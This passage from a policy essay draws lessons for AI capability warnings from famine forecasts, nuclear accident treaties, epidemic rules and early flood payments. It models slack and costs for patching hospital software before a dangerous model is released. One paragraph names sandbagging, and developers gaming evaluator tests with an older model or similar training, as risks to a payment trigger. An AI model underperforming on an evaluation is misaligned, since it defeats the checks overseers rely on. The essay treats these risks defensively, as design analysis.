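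Seal and Bailey consider politics a key cause. But the conflict with al Shabaab can't be the whole explanation, because the same drought struck Kenya and Ethiopia, where accurate warnings also brought too little early action. Scoop's *Failure To Respond To Early Signs Of Famine Cost Lives* reports that Oxfam and Save the Children blamed a culture of risk aversion for a six-month delay in large-scale aid across the region. Ten years later, the two charities' *Dangerous delay 2* concluded that the world was again responding too late.

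The famine case differs from AI in several ways. A famine develops over months, and outsiders can check a forecast against rainfall and food prices. Unlike an AI developer, FEWS NET had no product to sell, and attackers could not use its bulletins. These differences should have made its warnings easier to act on than a developer's, so the delay in Somalia is a bad sign for AI. But donors were spending money on people in another country who could not hold them to account. A bank that updates its software after a capability warning is protecting itself, so it has a stronger reason to act quickly.

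### Nuclear accidents and the two conventions of 1986

After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet government did not publicly announce the accident for two days, until after a Swedish power plant had detected the radiation. Governments adopted two treaties within five months, according to Flakus and Johnson of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

One treaty requires governments to report any accident that releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that could affect another country. They must give its time, place and nature to the countries affected and to the IAEA. Under the other, the IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*, governments tell the agency in advance which experts, equipment and materials they could provide to help.

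A small country that learns of an approaching radioactive cloud may have few instruments to measure it and few doctors who can treat radiation injuries, so it needs a treaty on assistance as well as one on notification. It would lose time if it had to start looking for specialists after the accident. The assistance treaty doesn't guarantee help, though, because each government decides whether it can provide what another asks for.

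AI has no equivalent of that list. Even if a developer promptly reported a dangerous finding to a volunteer who maintains widely used software, the volunteer would have nobody to help with the repair. A register of security engineers who had agreed to take urgent work would fill part of this gap.

Experts on the register would be needed in many places at once, which seldom happens to nuclear specialists. A reactor accident happens in one place, so experts from many countries can go there. A model that can attack many kinds of software threatens thousands of organizations, and they would all want the same engineers. AI dangers are also harder to detect from abroad. Sweden could measure the radiation from Chernobyl without Soviet cooperation, but a test result inside an AI company leaves no trace that a foreign government could pick up.

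### Epidemics and the lost month

The International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, set strict deadlines. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) reproduces the parts amended that year. A government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of assessing an event that may be an international emergency. Each country designates an office for this and confirms its contact details every year. If WHO's director-general and the country disagree about whether there is an emergency, they have 48 hours to reach agreement before the director-general can decide under a set procedure.

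The 24-hour limit starts when the assessment is finished, not with the first patient, so a slow assessment can still add weeks. New York's 72-hour rule for AI incidents has the same weakness.

On January 30, 2020, WHO declared the COVID-19 outbreak an international emergency, its highest level of alarm at the time. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response concluded in *COVID-19* (2021) that the declaration did not lead to an urgent, coordinated response worldwide, and called February "a lost month". Too many governments waited, taking serious action only after cases had risen dramatically. A few countries recognized the danger early, acted quickly and kept their epidemics small.

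Vaccine research was an exception. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccines against diseases likely to cause epidemics, was sponsoring some of the first candidates by January 20, ten days before the declaration. The world then had fewer than 600 known cases. The coalition could move so fast because its founders had set it up in 2017 with money and a clear purpose, and it didn't need to persuade a government that this virus deserved a new program.

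An AI capability differs from a virus in at least one important way. Doctors in any country can count patients and laboratories can study samples, so the evidence about a virus soon no longer depends on whoever reported it. The developer of an unreleased AI model still holds most of the evidence about it on the day of release.

### Paying before the flood

With a pre-agreed trigger, the parties decide in advance what action they will take or what budget they will release if a certain condition is met, so no new decision is needed when that happens. Bailey recommended such triggers for famine response because they take the decision away from officials who fear blame and politicians who have other priorities.

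In 2020, the UN tried a forecast-triggered program on the Jamuna River in Bangladesh. According to *The Importance of Being Early* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026), the organizers decided beforehand which forecast would start the program, what each agency would do, and where the money would come from. The program had two triggers, and the earlier one did not commit anyone to paying.

| Date in July 2020 | What happened |
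|---|---|
| 4 | Forecasts gave a better than even chance of a flood of a size expected once in five years. The World Food Programme began choosing areas and phoning households to check their details |
| 11 | The forecast put the river 0.85 meters above the official danger level, which released the money |
| 14 | More than half of the households received their payment |
| 17 | Forecast date of the flood's peak at the main measuring station |
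| 30 | The last households received their payment |

The program sent 23,434 poor households enough money for about two weeks of food. On average, they received it seven days before the water peaked in their area. In the previous severe flood, in 2019, aid money from the same UN fund arrived 100 days after the peak.

Pople and colleagues compared these households with others on the same lists that had no active account with the payment company the program used. About 21% of the households that got the money moved livestock to safety, compared with 17% of the others. In a smaller survey five months later, 29% of the households without the money recalled going at least a full day without eating during the flood, compared with about 11% of those with it. Three months after the payment, recipients rated their life satisfaction at about 2.4 out of 10, compared with 2.0 for the others. That difference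 had disappeared by the fifth month, although adults in the recipient households were still eating better.

The study was not randomized, and people who keep a payment account active may differ from others in ways the researchers couldn't measure. It also had no group that received the same amount soon after the flood, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from paying early. The payment may have worked partly as a warning, since recipients were slightly more likely to say they had been warned. But the dates are not in doubt, and they show that payments can go out within three days of a trigger.

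The wider pilot, which included other kinds of aid, reached 321,715 people instead of the planned 390,000, according to the Anticipation Hub's *Bangladesh Rapid Response*. The pilot's organizers concluded that they should store supplies near the river in advance.

An AI version could copy the two triggers. If a developer gave notice that it "cannot rule out" a capability, cheap work would start, such as checking contacts and listing the software at risk. A result from an external evaluator would release money for repairs. For example, the evaluator could keep 20 attack tasks secret, and the fund could pay if a model completed at least five. Ministers and executives would then not have to decide whether the wording of a blog post justified spending.

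Such a test is easier to manipulate than a river gauge, whose reading nobody along the river can change. A developer might train a model on similar tasks or give the evaluator an older version. Sandbagging and saturation would also be problems, as in any capability test. These problems are manageable if the evaluator writes the tests and can replace them, but a trigger based on the developer's own score would give the developer control over everyone else's budget.

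### When an uncertain warning is worth acting on

Weather forecasters have a simple rule for deciding whether to act on an uncertain forecast. Let C be the cost of acting, L the loss that acting would avert, and p the probability of the event. Someone who acts pays C. Someone who doesn't act loses p × L on average. Acting is therefore worthwhile when:

p > C/L

*Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) gives an example in which precautions cost a tenth of the loss they would prevent, so someone using the forecast should take them whenever the probability of that loss is above 10%. If the forecast is 20%, they should act even though nothing will happen four times out of five.

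Bailey's figures allow the same calculation for drought. In the Wajir district of Kenya, early action would cost an estimated $85 million and an emergency response $257 million, so C/L is about 33%. In southern Ethiopia, the figures are $209 million and $1,614 million, or about 13%. Donors in Ethiopia could act early on seven false alarms and still spend less than they would on one emergency response. These estimates count only the cost of the aid. Including the deaths that early action prevents would lower both percentages, perhaps by a lot.

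A hospital that receives a capability warning has to work out its own p, which is not the probability that the model has the ability. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the hospital can bring forward its software updates for $20,000 and that this would avert a $2 million loss if it were attacked. C/L is then 1%. The hospital thinks that if the model has the ability, there is a 50% chance that criminals will soon get hold of it or something similar, and a 10% chance that they will then attack this hospital. The rest depends on the developer:

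| Chance that the model has the ability | Chance of an attack on this hospital | Is it above 1%? |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% × 50% × 10% = 0.25% | No |
| 60% | 60% × 50% × 10% = 3% | Yes |

"Cannot rule out" fits both rows, so the hospital can't tell whether to spend the money, however good its own estimates are. If the developer had said "about 30%", the answer would be 1.5%, and the hospital should spend it.

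Very cheap precautions don't need such a precise figure. Checking an emergency contact list might cost $200 and reduce the loss from an attack by $200,000. That gives a C/L of 0.1%, so the check is worth doing in either row of the table. A vague warning can therefore justify a phone call or an inventory, but not an expensive shutdown. Bailey similarly advised aid agencies to start with measures that would be useful even if the crisis never came.

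The rule also assumes that whoever pays for the precaution would otherwise bear the loss. A company that makes hospital software might have to spend $1 million on a repair that, in an attack, would save its customers $20 million but the company only $500,000. The repair is worth making for society if the probability of an attack is above 5%, but the company would lose money on it even if an attack were certain. A fund that pays for repairs could correct this, as could a law that made the company liable for more of the loss.

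### False alarms and fatigue

A rule that tells people to act at 10% will produce many alarms after which nothing happens, and people may stop listening. Roulston and Smith, in *The boy who cried wolf*, add this to the calculation by assuming that only a share q of the people who receive a warning act on it. The average cost after a warning is then:

q × C + (1 − q) × p × L

Without a warning, the average cost is p × L. Subtracting the average cost with a warning shows that the warning saves q × (p × L − C), so it saves half as much if half as many people respond.

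This can make it sensible to hold back some warnings that would be worthwhile on their own. Suppose that C is 1 and L is 10, so people should act when the probability of a threat is above 10%. Suppose also that in a given period there are 10 threats with a probability of 50% and 40 with a probability of 15%. The response rates below are invented.

| Policy | Share who act | Total saved |
|---|---|---|
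| Warn only about the 10 likelier threats | 80% | 10 × 0.8 × (5 − 1) = 32 |
| Warn about all 50 | 50% | 10 × 0.5 × (5 − 1) + 40 × 0.5 × (1.5 − 1) = 30 |

The result depends on how much the response rate falls. If it fell only to 60%, warning about everything would save 36 and be the better policy.

There is less evidence for warning fatigue than people often assume, at least from famines. One aid worker told Bailey that "the map of Somalia is painted red every year", and Bailey thought that constant emergencies had arguably made the aid system less responsive. But donors responded slowly to a food crisis in Ethiopia in 2000 and much faster to another in 2003, after Ethiopia had become an important ally against terrorism. If fatigue were the main problem, the later response should have been slower. People who had other reasons not to act can also use fatigue as an excuse.

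AI warnings carry a particular risk of being mistaken for false alarms. Each of the three times OpenAI warned about a threshold, it later applied that threshold, but someone who had expected a disaster each time might remember the warnings as false alarms. Successful precautions can also make a warning look like a false alarm because, as Bailey notes of famines, it is hard to prove that early action prevented a crisis and that the forecast wasn't exaggerated.

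Developers could reduce the confusion by publishing, a few months after each warning, what they had expected and what had happened. If a developer gave a 30% probability to each of ten separate findings and about three proved correct, its warnings would deserve trust even though most of the models lacked the dangerous capability. A statement that a developer "cannot rule out" a capability can't be scored this way, because no outcome would show it was wrong.

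### A timetable for 27 days

Whether defenders can finish in time comes down to a subtraction:

slack = lead time − (time to verify + time to decide + time to carry out)

Lead time here is the time between the warning and the model's release. Negative slack means the model comes out before the work is done. OpenAI warned about Astra 27 days before the release began, so 27 days is a realistic lead time to plan with.

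Suppose a developer finds that its model can break into a widely used hospital records system and privately warns a coordinator the same day. The coordinator has to reach the company that makes the software. An external evaluator checks the finding, someone decides what to do, and a public fund pays for extra engineers. The company then writes and tests a repair, and the hospitals install it.

Nobody has published how long these steps take in AI. The figures in the "nothing arranged" column are hypothetical, except for three of the ten days of checking, which are the three days Apollo Research had with Astra. Some of the durations in the other column come from Astra, epidemics and floods.

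| Step | Who holds it | Days, nothing arranged | Days, arranged beforehand | Basis for the shorter time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the right person | Coordinator | 3 | 1 | Hypothetical, with a contact list that someone checks every year |
| Verify | External evaluator | 10 | 3 | Apollo's three days, with access agreed in advance |
| Decide | A named official, with a deputy | 7 | 2 | The 48-hour limit in the health regulations |
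| Release the money | Manager of the fund | 10 | 3 | Bangladesh, from trigger to first payments |
| Repair and install | Software company, then hospitals | 14 | 14 | Hypothetical |
| **Total** | | **44** | **23** | |
| **Slack in 27 days** | | **−17** | **4** | |

If nothing is arranged in advance, the hospitals finish the repair 17 days after the model comes out, but if the contacts, decision rule and funding are already in place, they finish four days before. The repair takes the same time in both cases. The 21-day difference comes from phone calls, contracts, meetings and payments, most of which people can deal with before there is any warning.

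The four-day margin is thin. Apollo said it could establish little in its three days, and if the evaluator needed a week, the extra time would use up the margin. Hospitals that took a month to install the repair would not finish before the release, however well everyone else had prepared.

The company can gain time by starting before the finding is confirmed, as the World Food Programme did when it phoned households on July 4. Suppose it can do half of its 14 days of work, such as finding the affected code and drafting a repair, without extra money. It starts on day 1, while the evaluator, the official and the fund manager spend eight days on their steps, finishing on day 9. The remaining seven days of work end on day 16, leaving 11 days of slack. If the finding turns out to be wrong, the company has wasted a week of some engineers' time.

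Preparation would also have mattered for OpenAI's other warnings. Of its three lead times, only the 57 days before GPT-5.3-Codex would have been long enough for the 44-day response, but all three would have been long enough for the 23-day response. Neither response would leave time to develop a vaccine against a biological threat.

Defenders can't calculate their slack unless the developer tells them the earliest release date. A developer could also ask the most important defenders how long they need and set the release date accordingly. This would be expensive if the slowest defender needed six months, and competitors might not wait. But the developer would at least know how much risk it was creating by choosing an earlier date.

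The "who holds it" column matters as much as the number of days. In the US, nobody holds the coordinator's job, and the fund doesn't exist. Each step needs a named person and a deputy who can act when that person is on vacation. The coordinator should phone them rather than email, for the reasons Bailey found in aid agencies, and should write down the time of each handover and the reason for each decision, including a decision to do nothing. A yearly drill with an invented finding would reveal outdated phone numbers and replace the table's hypothetical durations with measured ones.

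### Ending the alert

Defenders can't keep extra staff on duty indefinitely, and an alert that never ends will lead people to ignore the next one. To avoid this, the health regulations make WHO's temporary recommendations expire after three months unless the director-general extends them, for up to three months at a time. The director-general also decides when the emergency is over, after consulting the countries concerned.

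An AI alert could follow the same pattern, with the coordinator in the director-general's place. The developer should not make this decision, because it may want to announce that the danger has passed just before it releases the model. The coordinator could end the alert early in either of two cases:

- an external evaluator finds strong evidence that the model lacks the ability;
- the software company has issued a repair, and an agreed share of hospitals, say 95%, have installed it.

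The alert should continue after the model is released. Criminals may only then start trying to get past its safeguards, and open-weight models with similar cyber abilities may follow four to seven months after the frontier. A three-month alert would expire before most of them arrived, so the coordinator would need to renew it at least once unless the repairs were complete. Each renewal should state what has changed and what defenders still have to do, because hospital administrators would have little reason to read a notice that only repeated the original warning.
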